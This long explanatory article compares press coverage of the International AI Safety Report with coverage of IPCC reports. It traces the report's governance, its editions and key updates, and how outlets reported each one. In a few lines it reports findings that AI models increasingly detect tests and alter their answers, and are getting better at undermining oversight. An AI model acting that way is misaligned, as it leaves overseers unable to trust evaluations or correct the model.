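# Press coverage of the International AI Safety Report compared with that of IPCC reports

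## What are the International AI Safety Report and the IPCC?

The International AI Safety Report (the AI report) is a recurring survey of research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries, and how developers and governments can manage those risks. General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images and generating code, whereas a facial recognition system does one. An international team of researchers writes the AI report under Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate science for its 195 member governments. Bengio and the British government have described the AI report as inspired by the IPCC. This raises the question of whether a report partly modeled on the IPCC's work gets similar press coverage and, if not, why.

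### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-nine countries, including China and the United States, attended along with the European Union. On the first day they issued the Bletchley Declaration, committing to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models. On the second day the summit's chair commissioned a report on the science. The UK government's *“State of the Science” Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the terms. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, would chair the report, which would summarise the best existing research and produce no new material. It would be published before the next summit and would make no policy or regulatory recommendations.

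That last condition still holds. The edition of February 2026, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), synthesises evidence and recommends no specific policy.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), published three months after the summit, set out the working rules. They give the chair wide authority to decide the scope, choose the writers and settle the content, including the final wording. Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel, which began with 31 seats, one for a nominee of each participant at Bletchley and one for a nominee of the UN. Panel members meet at least twice per report and comment on drafts. If they can't agree, the chair decides, and a member who still objects may have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

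Ireland's nominee objected that the general tone of the report's first version was "excessively negative", according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper that grew out of an expert workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School. The objection was published, and the report was still released.

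The 2026 edition had more than 30 writers, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers under Bengio. Senior advisers, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu, commented on the draft. So did civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the official page for the previous edition, denies any industry or government influence over the content. That is too strong if taken literally, since the writers considered reviewers' comments and used some of them, but neither companies nor governments had a vote on the text.

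The British government is the closest thing the International AI Safety Report has to a funder. It commissioned the work and has supplied a secretariat from the start, and the Crown owns the copyright. By 2026 the secretariat had nine named staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and five at Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

The first version, an interim report, appeared on 17 May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit (Buckley, 2024, *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report*, written for the trade association techUK). The rules scheduled the first full edition for the last quarter of 2024. It came slightly late, on 29 January 2025, but in time for the Paris summit in February.

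Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that no single annual report could keep up with the field, and they introduced the key update, a short publication on one area of change. PR Newswire carried the announcement of the first, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, in October 2025. The second key update, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, followed in November and covered technical safeguards and risk management. Bengio said in AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* that it was meant to give decision-makers timely updates until the next full edition.

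That edition came out on 3 February 2026, ahead of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Bengio's team made it narrower than its predecessor, limiting it to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, partly to avoid duplicating work at the UN.

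| Publication | Date | Length | Experts | Summit it preceded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | Citations alone fill 40 pages | Over 70 | Seoul, May 2024 |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | Nearly 300 pages | 96 | Paris, February 2025 |
| First key update | 15 October 2025 | Short | Over 100 (whole series) | None directly |
| Second key update | 25 November 2025 | Short | Over 100 (whole series) | None directly |
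| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | 156 pages before the references | Over 100 | New Delhi, February 2026 |

The expert totals combine people who wrote with people who advised. Bengio's *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* counts 32 panel nominees and 26 senior advisers among the roughly 70 experts behind the interim report. For the 2025 edition, the UK government's launch-day press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, rounded the total up to 100 and described all of them as "put forward by 30 countries". But under the rules, countries put forward only the panel, and the chair appointed everyone else.

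The February 2026 edition appears to be the latest. At the New Delhi summit, Bengio made a personal pledge to keep supporting such reporting but gave no date, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The next summit in the series will meet in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). If a third edition followed the earlier pattern, it would come out in the months before that summit. Bengio has also co-chaired a different document, the preliminary report that the UN's scientific panel on AI released on 1 July 2026, as Mila announced.

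The series still had no permanent host when its second full edition appeared. In January 2025 the British government promised to provide the secretariat until participating countries agreed on "a suitable long-term international home". A year later, the secretariat was still in London and Montreal. In the summer of 2024, Pouget and colleagues had named three candidates: the network of national AI safety institutes, whose own future was uncertain; the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has a strong record of similar work but a restricted membership; and the International Science Council, which has fewer geopolitical complications but weaker funding.

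### The IPCC

Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the IPCC in 1988. Scientists from many countries assess what the published literature supports, but the IPCC does no climate research of its own. Its member governments decide which reports to commission.

The IPCC's main product is the assessment report, a full survey of the science that takes five to seven years. Three working groups write one part each. Working Group I covers the physical science of the climate, Working Group II covers the impacts of climate change and how societies can adapt, and Working Group III covers mitigation, which means cutting emissions and removing greenhouse gases from the air. A shorter synthesis report then combines the three parts. Between assessment reports, the IPCC publishes special reports on single questions. The best known is the Special Report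 on Global Warming of 1.5°C (SR15), released on 8 October 2018.

An IPCC assessment cycle consists of several reports released separately. The sixth cycle, the most recent the IPCC has completed, produced seven between October 2018 and March 2023: three special reports, three working group reports and a synthesis report. Each had its own launch and its own chance at front-page coverage. Coverage therefore varies from one IPCC report to another, and the AI report may look better or worse depending on which of the seven it is compared with.

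Each IPCC report opens with a Summary for Policymakers, which governments approve line by line before release. Pouget and colleagues say this process creates strong political buy-in, which helps findings pass directly into national and international policy. They add that it is slow and expensive, and that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise.

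### An "IPCC for AI"

Neither the Bletchley statement that created the AI report nor the rules of February 2024 mention the IPCC. The comparison began with the interim report in May 2024, which Bengio introduced as "inspired by" the IPCC, pointing to the report's panel of experts from 30 nations. The same month, *Publication of the International Scientific Report*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted a remark from Twitter calling it "the closest thing we've got to an IPCC report for AI".

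By January 2025, the comparison with the IPCC was part of the International AI Safety Report's publicity. The UK government listed "Inspired by the UN's IPCC Report" among the three points at the top of its press release, and Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) used nearly the same phrase in its opening sentence. Both were written for journalists, and a familiar name helps them quickly understand a document they don't know.

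"Inspired by" is a loose claim, though, and it has to be. Set side by side, the two have these features in common and these differences:

- Both assess published research and add none of their own.
- Both draw on experts whom governments nominate, and both stop short of telling governments what to do.
- Both publish repeatedly, but full editions of the AI report have come about a year apart, against five to seven years for an IPCC assessment.
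- Governments approve the IPCC's summaries. Their nominees only comment on the AI report, and the chair has the last word.
- The IPCC has 195 member governments. The AI report's panel in 2026 had nominees from 29 countries, the United States no longer among them, plus the UN, the EU and the OECD.
- The IPCC is a standing institution with fixed working groups and relies on peer-reviewed literature. The AI report has a temporary secretariat and a single writing team, and it cites work that has not gone through peer review, because much research on advanced AI never does.

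The AI report and the IPCC differ mostly in the features that bind governments to the result. This was deliberate, or at least defensible, because 195 governments would struggle to agree on a description of a technology that changes within months. Pouget and colleagues recommended two separate efforts. The UN would run a slow, broad, government-led process modelled on the IPCC, while independent scientists would keep producing a fast annual assessment of advanced AI, like Bengio's report. On that view, the AI report was never the IPCC for AI, and no such body yet existed. They doubted that creating one would be easy, since similar bodies founded after the IPCC had failed to gain the same influence.

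### Attention spikes

In this comparison, an attention spike is a short, sharp rise in articles, broadcasts, searches or shares above the usual level around an event. The usual level affects how large the spike looks. Suppose a group of newspapers normally runs 40 climate stories a day and runs 100 on the day of an IPCC release. The spike is the extra 60 stories, a rise of 150 percent. If the same newspapers already run 200 stories a day about AI, 60 extra stories on the day of an AI report are a rise of only 30 percent, which could be mistaken on a graph for normal daily variation.

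All three main releases of the AI report came within two weeks of a summit, as the Bletchley commission more or less required. Summits draw press coverage of their own because heads of government and technology executives attend, so a rise in AI stories in early February 2025 could be due to the report, the Paris summit or both. Counting only articles that name the report avoids this problem but misses any that use its findings without naming it.

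## How much attention does an IPCC report get when it is released?

The IPCC's secretariat counts the press coverage of its releases and gives the totals to member governments in progress reports. Most of the worldwide figures come from these reports, so the IPCC is usually measuring its own coverage. Climate campaigners, a media watchdog and a few others have also counted coverage. The totals range from 53 newspaper stories to 739,000 "pieces", in large part because the counters chose different outlets, periods and kinds of item.

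### The 1.5°C report of 2018

SR15, the special report on 1.5°C of warming, is the usual benchmark. According to the IPCC's *Communication and Outreach Activities* (2019), online and print outlets ran over 11,000 articles about it on 8 and 9 October 2018, the day of release and the day after. By 30 October they had run over 20,800, across 168 countries. Television and radio ran over 5,800 items in the first two days and over 9,400 by 30 October, counting only English-language broadcasters. The IPCC called this coverage unprecedented for one of its reports.

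Coverage was heaviest in the United States, Germany, France, the UK and Canada, with China and India also in the top ten. The IPCC admitted that it needed to do more to reach the media in much of the developing world, including most of Africa, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. The story reached 168 countries, but we can infer very little from that total about how prominent it was in most of them.

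Readers also shared one BBC article, about a "final call" to avert climate catastrophe, 1.275 million times. Over the preceding year, the only item on climate change that got more shares was a National Geographic video of a starving polar bear, which got slightly more. A CNN article on SR15 got 495,000 shares.

None of these figures shows how far SR15 lifted climate coverage above its usual level. For that, the IPCC quoted the Media and Climate Change Observatory at the University of Colorado Boulder, which tracks climate coverage around the world month by month. The observatory found 43 percent more coverage in October 2018 than in September, and 51 percent more than in October 2017. (Its summary describes the second figure as more than a doubling, which is a mistake. A doubling would be a rise of 100 percent.)

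The 43 percent rise in worldwide climate coverage from September to October was large, but SR15 was not the only cause. The observatory also pointed to the aftermath of hurricanes and typhoons. Coverage rose most in Africa, by 79 percent, and least in Asia, by 24 percent. The African figure is compatible with the IPCC's complaint about thin coverage there, because even a small increase is a large percentage of a low starting level.

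### The reports that followed

The IPCC published two more special reports in 2019, and neither got nearly as much coverage as SR15. The first, on climate change and land, appeared on 8 August. The IPCC's *Communication and Outreach Activities* (2020) gives 4,830 articles for that day and 7,520 for the first week. The second, on the ocean and the frozen parts of the planet, followed on 25 September, with 6,060 articles that day and 8,870 in the first week. Its timing helped somewhat, because the UN Secretary-General had held a climate summit two days earlier, and *Time* and the *Economist* devoted issues to climate change around then.

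SR15 got more articles in two days than either of these reports got in seven. Its two-day count was nearly 50% higher than the land report's count for a week, and the gap would have been larger if SR15's articles had also been counted for a full week.

For 2019, the IPCC also counted unique headlines. The land report's 7,520 articles had only 2,363 different headlines, and the ocean report's 8,870 had 2,439, so each headline ran three or four times on average. This is probably because newspapers and websites reprint stories from news agencies such as Reuters, and the monitoring software counts every copy. Each reprint reaches new readers, but all the article totals overstate how many separate stories journalists wrote.

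The next release came on 9 August 2021, when the IPCC published the first part of its sixth assessment report, on the physical science of the climate. Lynn and Peeva (2021), in *Communications in the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report cycle*, state that it broke all records for coverage of an IPCC report, but they give no figure. Both worked on communications at the IPCC, though they were writing in a personal capacity.

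Two other sources give figures for the IPCC's August 2021 report, but neither figure is directly comparable with SR15's 20,800 articles. The IPCC (2021) reported more than 739,000 items between 9 and 23 August, from 195 countries and in 72 languages, but that total includes social media posts as well as press coverage. The Global Strategic Communications Council (GSCC), a network of climate communicators, counted only articles. Its *Newsletter global climate diplomacy Aug21* (2021) reports over 64,000 worldwide, based on a search for keywords related to the IPCC. The search covered 26 July, two weeks before the release, to 13 August, and would have picked up previews and articles about other subjects that mentioned the IPCC.

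The record claim probably still holds. The IPCC counted 20,800 articles, 9,400 broadcast items and 284,000 social media posts about SR15 in 23 days, or roughly 314,000 items when combined in the same way as the 2021 figures. The 2021 report had more than twice as many in 15 days. Better monitoring software could explain some of that growth, but the separate count of articles also rose, to about three times the SR15 figure.

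The third part of the assessment, on cutting emissions, came out on 4 April 2022. The IPCC's *Working Group III contribution to the Sixth Assessment Report* (2022) reports 48,400 articles about it, "approximately twice" the number for SR15. This comparison overstates the increase, because the IPCC started counting SR15's articles on the day of release but counted the 2022 report's from two weeks before release to two weeks after. Governments were still negotiating the summary during the first two weeks, so few articles from that period can have reported its findings.

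The synthesis report of March 2023, which closed the cycle, received nearly 7,000 pieces in top-tier media and 108,000 social media posts in its first 72 hours. Counting only top-tier media makes a large difference. The IPCC's monitoring system found only 2,916 mentions of the IPCC in "top news sources" in all of 2018, even though SR15 alone had 11,000 articles in two days that year. So 7,000 top-tier pieces in three days may well be strong press coverage. On social media, the synthesis report looks much weaker than the 2021 report, which had over 470,000 items of all kinds in its first two days. Even if all 64,000 of the articles GSCC counted appeared in those two days, about 400,000 other items would remain.

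| Release | Articles | Period counted | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR15, October 2018 | Over 11,000 | First 2 days | IPCC |
| SR15, October 2018 | Over 20,800 | First 23 days | IPCC |
| Land, August 2019 | 7,520 | First 7 days | IPCC |
| Ocean and ice, September 2019 | 8,870 | First 7 days | IPCC |
| Physical science, August 2021 | Over 64,000 | 14 days before release, then first 5 days | GSCC |
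| Cutting emissions, April 2022 | 48,400 | 2 weeks before release to 2 weeks after | IPCC |

The largest figure in the table is more than eight times the smallest. The true spread must be narrower, since the counts for 2021 and 2022 include the weeks before release and may come from broader searches. But only a very large correction would make the land report's figure equal to that of the August 2021 report.

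### Record coverage, weaker response

The number of articles depends on editors. What readers do with the articles is a separate matter, and here the order of the reports changes. NewsWhip, a company that tracks how people engage with news on social media, added up the likes, comments and shares that stories about three IPCC reports received in the first three days after release. The results appeared in Axios' *Internet response to dire UN climate report was muted vs. 2018*:

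- SR15 in 2018: 1.76 million interactions
- the land report in 2019: 286,000
- the physical science report in 2021: 985,000

SR15 drew six times the response of the land report and nearly twice that of the 2021 report, even though the 2021 report supposedly broke all records.

There is no contradiction in this. Outlets can publish three times as many stories while the average story gets a fraction of the attention, and the two reports of 2019 show how loosely the two quantities are connected. By the IPCC's figures the ocean report had more articles than the land report in its first week, but fewer than half as many social interactions, about 255,000 against 555,000. That works out at 29 interactions per article for the ocean report and 74 for the land report, only seven weeks apart. A single CNN story, on how a plant-based diet can fight climate change, had 173,100 shares. People have opinions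 about dinner. (The IPCC's figure for the land report is almost double NewsWhip's, partly because it covers a week instead of three days. It's best to compare each counter only with itself.)

One very popular story, rather than a broad fall in public interest, may also explain much of the gap between 2018 and 2021. A BBC story in 2018 had 1.275 million shares by the IPCC's count. NewsWhip's most popular story of 2021, also from the BBC, had 119,000 interactions, and the next two, from USA Today and the New York Times, had 102,000 and 80,000. The IPCC's count may cover months, while NewsWhip's covers three days, so one can't simply subtract the story's shares from the 1.76 million interactions in 2018. But the two years differ by 775,000 interactions, so the story could account for most of the gap even if many of its shares came after those three days.

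Axios offered two other explanations. Dire warnings may no longer have shocked people as much as they had in 2018, or the report or its coverage may have been so alarming that people turned away. We can't tell from total likes and shares which is right, or rule out the possibility that people had changed how they used social media in the intervening three years.

### What individual outlets gave it

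Worldwide totals sound enormous because they add up thousands of outlets. The picture for any one of them is more modest.

The watchdog group Media Matters measured American television coverage of an IPCC report on a single day, 9 August 2021. In *Corporate TV News spent over two hours covering landmark climate report*, Fisher and Cooper searched transcripts for references to the report and then timed the segments. They counted a segment only if the report was its stated topic or at least two speakers discussed it with each other, and they left out passing mentions and trailers for later items. They included only the morning and evening news on ABC, CBS, NBC and PBS, but all original programming on the cable channels, which gave the cable channels many more hours in which to mention the report.

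Seven television networks spent a total of 136 minutes on the report. CNN and MSNBC together spent 99 minutes, two-thirds of it on MSNBC. Fox News spent 15 minutes, some of it on guests who dispute mainstream climate science. The four broadcast networks spent 22 minutes in total, including nearly nine on PBS and a little over two on NBC.

Fisher and Cooper ranked the day of the report's release as the third major day of climate coverage that year. Cable news alone gave climate more than four hours on a single day in late January, when President Biden's executive orders on climate were in the news, and cable and broadcast together passed four hours again on Earth Day in April. The report, the most heavily covered in the IPCC's history, got about half as much airtime as Earth Day, although the comparison is a little unfair because the Earth Day figure includes climate and environmental stories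 of every kind.

French rolling news channels gave the same report even less attention. Bon Pote's *How the media, politicians (and lobbies) communicated on the IPCC report* (2021) relates that two journalists from Arrêt sur images, a media criticism site, reviewed 36 hours of BFMTV and CNEWS and found under an hour of coverage on each. The footballer Lionel Messi's move to Paris Saint-Germain got more. France also introduced its Covid health pass on the day of the release, and the murder of a priest was in the news. Bon Pote, a campaigning climate blog, was openly furious about the coverage but acknowledges that *Le Monde*, *Libération* and *La Croix* gave the report prominence.

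Newspaper counts go back further. The IPCC published the first part of its previous assessment, also on the physical science, on Friday 27 September 2013. Hope (2013), writing for the climate website Carbon Brief, searched a press database for "IPCC AND climate change" in nine British titles: the *Guardian*, *Times*, *Telegraph*, *Daily Mail* and *Independent*, plus four Sunday papers. Excluding duplicates, the search found 53 stories between 23 September and 4 October, about six per title, with 13 in the *Guardian* alone. Hope called the count a quick snapshot and did not claim it was a full content analysis. Unlike with the global totals, though, readers can see exactly what was counted.

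In their master's thesis at Aalborg University in Denmark, *Klimavitenskap på dagsorden* ("Climate science on the agenda"), Fridén and Hersvik (2023) analysed 429 articles on the sixth assessment from nine newspapers, three each from Denmark, Norway and Sweden. The articles came from the periods around the releases of the three working group reports and the synthesis report, an average of about 12 per newspaper per release. The first report, in August 2021, produced the most articles.

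Fridén and Hersvik also interviewed journalists at three of the papers and concluded that the coverage did not always centre on climate science. Articles often included the findings in a story about something else, with its own agenda. An automated search for "IPCC" counts such an article the same as a front-page report on the findings, so even a good count of "articles about the report" includes some that are about other things.

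### How quickly it fades

Most of the coverage comes at once, though the counts differ on almost everything else. The land report got 64 percent of its first week's articles on the first day, and the ocean report got 68 percent. Over the next six days, each averaged about 450 to 470 articles a day, less than a tenth of its first-day total.

In August 2021, attention took slightly longer to drop. Based on the IPCC's figures, there were more than 300,000 press items and social media posts on the day of release and 170,600 the next day. Another 265,300 followed over the 13 days after that, or about 20,000 a day, one-fifteenth of the release-day total. Google searches in France fell faster, and Bon Pote found that interest in the IPCC there lasted about 24 hours.

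Coverage in British newspapers in 2013 followed much the same curve, but a day later because print stories appeared the next morning. Hope found that it peaked at 19 stories, over a third of the total, on the Saturday after the Friday release. By the following Friday, the papers were running almost no stories about the report.

Coverage of SR15 also faded, but it lasted longer. Slightly more than half of its 20,800 articles appeared in the first two days. The rest averaged roughly 470 a day for three weeks, close to the daily rate for the two 2019 reports at the end of their first week. This sustained coverage is a better sign of SR15's unusual standing than the initial surge, which later reports seem to have matched or beaten.

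Even three weeks is too short a window to measure the attention SR15 received. Axios credits it with helping to fuel the youth climate movement around Greta Thunberg, whose protests made news through the following year, and Lynn and Peeva call it one of the most influential reports on climate change ever. Mentions of the IPCC in top news sources rose from 2,916 in 2018 to 4,644 in 2019, when the IPCC released two smaller special reports and a technical report on how to count emissions. Those releases must account for part of the increase, but some of it probably comes from stories on other subjects that mentioned SR15, which a count of launch coverage would miss. In August 2019, ten months after the release, 141 performers, scientists, politicians and members of the public spent 50 hours reading the whole of SR15 aloud at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe.

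## How did the press cover each edition of the AI report?

The IPCC gives its member governments totals for its press coverage. For the AI report, the evidence is the stories themselves. Anyone can read, date and compare them, but no list of them is complete, so any count is a minimum. News stories announce the report and summarize it. Explainers sort its contents under headings, often as a numbered list. News agencies write wire copy, which many outlets reprint. Trade magazines and law firms also write about the report, and some websites simply post the press release. All of these look alike in search results, but a law firm's note is not evidence of whether a newspaper editor thought the report was news.

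### The interim report, May 2024

Bengio's team published the interim report on Friday 17 May 2024, and at least five newsrooms wrote stories about it. In Britain, the Independent put *AI experts ‘uncertain’ on technology’s future, report says* (Landi, 2024) online at 2 p.m. that day. The story began with what AI could do for wellbeing, prosperity and research, then turned to disinformation, fraud, lost jobs and inequality. The Jersey Evening Post ran the same text, so it was probably agency copy and may well have reached other regional papers.

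Landi's story stays very close to the UK government's press release, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*. It quotes no scientist, but it quotes Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary who had commissioned the report, at greater length than the release did. In DevelopmentAid's copy of the release, Donelan's quotation ends with a remark about the global conversation on AI safety, and the department's own notes on the publication follow. Landi's story continues the quotation for three more paragraphs, so Donelan seems to recite the report's scope and timetable. This was probably an editing slip, but it could only have happened if Landi was working from the release.

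The government's press office also supplied the main point of the British coverage, which was that the experts disagree. The disagreement was real, but the coverage described it in the press office's words. GovTech Review's *Safety of advanced AI under the scientific spotlight*, which reproduces the release almost word for word, mentions "a lack of universal agreement among AI experts on a range of topics". Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* opens with nearly the same words and takes its headline from them. Landi also uses them, slightly rearranged.

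Canadian reporters wrote more about the document itself, no doubt partly because the chair works in Montreal. The Canadian Press (2024), the national news agency, sent out a story on 18 May that at least five sites carried. One was a local site in Barrie, Ontario, which credited *No expert consensus on AI risks, trajectory ‘remarkably uncertain’* to Karadeglija (2024). rdnewsnow (2024) kept that headline, and the radio station CJME also ran the text. Global News, a national broadcaster and the largest of these outlets, ran the story as *Will AI help or harm us?*, and the second half of its headline describes the report as "unsure".

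Karadeglija took the claim that the report was the first of its kind from the release, but took most of the quotations from the report itself. The article was therefore much more informative than a general statement that experts disagree. It reported that the experts agreed that the AI systems of the time posed no risk of escaping human control, a finding Landi left out, but disagreed about future systems that could plan and act on their own.

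The most thorough story came from The Logic, a Canadian subscription site covering business and technology. Hemmadi (2024), in *Bengio’s landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks*, called the report "the world's highest-stakes literature review". The article explained that progress had been fast because each year's leading systems used about two and a half times as much data and four times as much computing power as the previous year's, and got up to three times as much performance out of that power. Hemmadi wrote that the next stage was uncertain because developers might run out of data, chips or money, and that testing was weak because outside auditors often lacked access to the models. The article covered the risks late and called them "well-worn". The last paragraph reported separate news, that OpenAI was dissolving its team for the safety of future AI systems.

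The fifth newsroom was The Wire Report, which served the Canadian telecommunications industry. Its *International cooperation needed to tackle uncertain future of AI, says expert report* (2024) opened with the need for international collaboration, robust regulation and better research. That first sentence reads like three policy recommendations, although the AI report makes none.

Within days the interim report had become background in stories about the Seoul summit. The Associated Press' *Things to know about an AI safety summit in Seoul* (2024), dated 19 May, gives it two paragraphs towards the end, after the agenda, the guest list and a professor's complaint that the previous summit had produced nothing new. A second agency story, on the day the summit opened, led instead with a paper in *Science* in which 25 leading researchers accused governments of moving too slowly and demanded enforceable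 rules. The story appeared in Malaysia's The Star as *World leaders must 'get serious' about AI and its risk, experts warn* (2024), in the Irish Examiner as *Experts warn world leaders to 'get serious' about risks of AI* and on Ghana News Agency as *World leaders must ‘get serious’ about AI, experts warn at summit*.

The *Science* paper got the headline and the best quotation, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's complaint that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies. The interim report got four paragraphs lower down. One of them repeats Landi's sentence about the lack of universal agreement almost exactly, so apparently nobody had gone back to the report. Still, this was how the interim report reached readers in Malaysia and Ghana.

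### The first full report, January 2025

The first full edition got more attention than the interim report, and much of that attention came from a single agency story. The Associated Press published *General purpose AI could lead to array of new risks, experts say* from London on 29 January 2025, the day the report was released. The story opened with the dangers of widespread job losses, terrorism and AI systems "running amok", but the rest was more measured. In an interview with the agency, Bengio stressed that the experts disagreed about when AI would surpass people and what would follow, and added that "nobody has a crystal ball". The reporters noted that AI models could give step-by-step plans for biological weapons, but that it was unclear how useful those plans would be. They also correctly noted that the report made no policy recommendations.

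At least six other outlets in the United States printed this Associated Press story. A Detroit television station's site ran it with a photograph of Bengio, and a local radio site posted it at 8:06 that morning. The Long Island newspaper Newsday also ran it, as did Idaho Business Review, under the shortened headline *General purpose AI could lead to array of new risks*. Carrier Management, a magazine for insurance executives, published it unchanged on 4 February, including the statement that the Paris summit would take place "next month", although the summit was then six days away.

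One outlet, Euronews, did edit the agency's text. *AI could pose new risks such as job losses* replaced "running amok" with a reference to society losing control over the technology. It also quoted a sentence from the report that the agency had only paraphrased, so someone at Euronews had presumably looked at the report itself. But the editors cut every mention of Bengio, including the interview with him that was the agency's own reporting.

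Among the large outlets, the Guardian did the most original work. It ran a news story that led with DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot that had shaken financial markets that week, and a separate list of the report's main points. The list, *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* (Milmo, 2025), covered six topics: jobs, the environment, loss of control, bioweapons, cybersecurity and deepfakes. Its section on jobs went beyond the report, citing figures from the International Monetary Fund and the Tony Blair Institute, and Elon Musk's prediction that AI could replace all human work. In the section on loss of control, Bengio told the Guardian that the danger was not immediate because an AI that can't plan far ahead would struggle to escape anyone's control.

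The follow-up coverage came a week later and was more about Bengio than about the report. Sky News interviewed him, and local radio sites carried the story on 5 February. One ran Clarke (2025), *AI arms race 'risks amplifying the existential dangers of superintelligence'*. Later that morning another was running Coast FM's *'Godfather' of AI warns arms race risks amplifying dangers of 'superhuman' systems* (2025), which led with Bengio instead. Sky News used the same headline. The story used the report to introduce Bengio, as the author of a document due to be presented in Paris. TechRadar then wrote up the interview in *'AI Godfather' sounds the alarm on autonomous AI*.

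Bengio's presentation of the report at the École normale supérieure in Paris on 6 February led to a second syndicated story, which Free Malaysia Today and Kenya's The Standard both ran as *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025). The headline attributes the warning to the report, but the article is almost entirely Bengio's own views. He said that DeepSeek had sped up a dangerous race, that he saw no solution without government intervention, and that his greatest fear was that humanity might disappear within ten years. None of these views is the report's position. On human extinction, it says only that opinions vary greatly.

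Free Malaysia Today went further in a photo caption, crediting the report itself with pushing for tighter regulation. It was Bengio who had pushed for it, speaking on stage. Readers could hardly be expected to know that he may make recommendations personally, but that the report he chairs may not.

The Paris story is also one of the few to mention the IPCC. It describes Bengio's report as designed to match the climate panel's "now-familiar documents". The British government's press release featured the comparison prominently, but the Associated Press didn't use it, and neither did Milmo in the list of key points or the trade press in long articles on the report.

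Smaller outlets often covered the report by interviewing someone local who had been involved in it. For *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), the Irish technology site Silicon Republic interviewed Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member of the Expert Advisory Panel. Seoighe said that Ireland had objected to earlier drafts over the effect of AI on human rights and that the team in the UK had dealt with the objection in later versions. An Irish AI ethicist, Susan Leavy, had joined the core group of writers. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, interviewed Australia's contributor, Bronwyn Fox, who spoke about public trust and the energy use of data centres. These interviews contain facts about how the report was produced that the Guardian's list and the Associated Press story lack. About 30 countries were on the panel, so it is a little surprising that there weren't more such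 interviews.

Computer Weekly's *First international AI safety report published* is the most detailed news story on this edition. It covers the hidden labour of low-paid workers who prepare data, the concentration of the market in a few companies, and the gap between countries that develop AI and countries that don't (developers in the United States made 56 percent of notable general-purpose models in 2023). But few people outside the technology industry read Computer Weekly.

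A few stories came later. Lowey (2025) covered the report on 12 February in *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents pursuing a goal*, written for a Canadian newsletter on research policy. Most of the article is behind a paywall. The Philippine Star's *‘AI risks include child porn, existential threats’* (2025), which has the most lurid headline of any of these stories, appeared on 18 February, almost three weeks after the release and a week after the summit had ended.

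### The key updates, October and November 2025

Unlike the full reports, the first key update had a simple series of numbers. According to the PR Newswire release, leading AI systems could solve none of a set of real software engineering problems at the beginning of 2024, about 40 percent at the beginning of 2025 and over 60 percent by the time Bengio's team finished writing. By publication on 15 October, the figure had passed 70 percent. The release also reported that AI models increasingly detected tests and changed their answers in response.

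The Australian news agency AAP posted this release on its website, as it did with the one for the second key update in November. These posts aren't news coverage, because AAP collects press releases for its clients to look through, and it notes under the text that it had no part in creating it. It is unclear whether any major newspaper or broadcaster reported on either update.

The Guardian's coverage of the new annual report in February 2026 is an indirect sign that the first update's findings were still newsworthy months later. The October release had announced that several developers were adding safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The Guardian listed this among the annual report's takeaways, in quite similar words, along with the finding about models that recognise tests. The article mentions the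 January 2025 report but no publication in between, so a reader who relied on its list would have thought that nothing in the series had come out for a year.

### The second full report, February 2026

Milmo covered the second full edition as well. Milmo (2026), in *‘Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions’*, appeared on the Guardian's website at 5 a.m. on 3 February, the day of release. The paper labelled it an explainer, and it lists seven takeaways:

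- AI models are improving, but unevenly.
- Deepfakes are getting better and more common.
- Developers have introduced safeguards against biological and chemical risks.
- AI companions have become popular very quickly.
- AI can't yet carry out cyberattacks entirely by itself.
- AI systems are getting better at undermining oversight.
- The effect on jobs remains unclear.

Two of the seven, on cyberattacks and jobs, report that something has not happened or that nobody knows. Milmo also took care to explain in the introduction that the report describes the state of play and doesn't recommend policies. On mental health, Milmo gave both the figure that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users, about 490,000 people a week, show signs of an acute crisis and the finding that there is no clear evidence that chatbots cause such problems. As in 2025, the article includes other news, such as the lawsuit against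 OpenAI by the family of Adam Raine, an American teenager who killed himself.

The headline writer picked out deepfakes and companions, which are the two items closest to readers' daily lives. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* reprinted the article without them in the headline, leaving only the name of a report that few of its readers would have known. (The Guardian's version had at least one devoted reader. Somebody saved a copy at 8:23 that evening, and it ended up on the website of a learning group for retired people in Macclesfield.)

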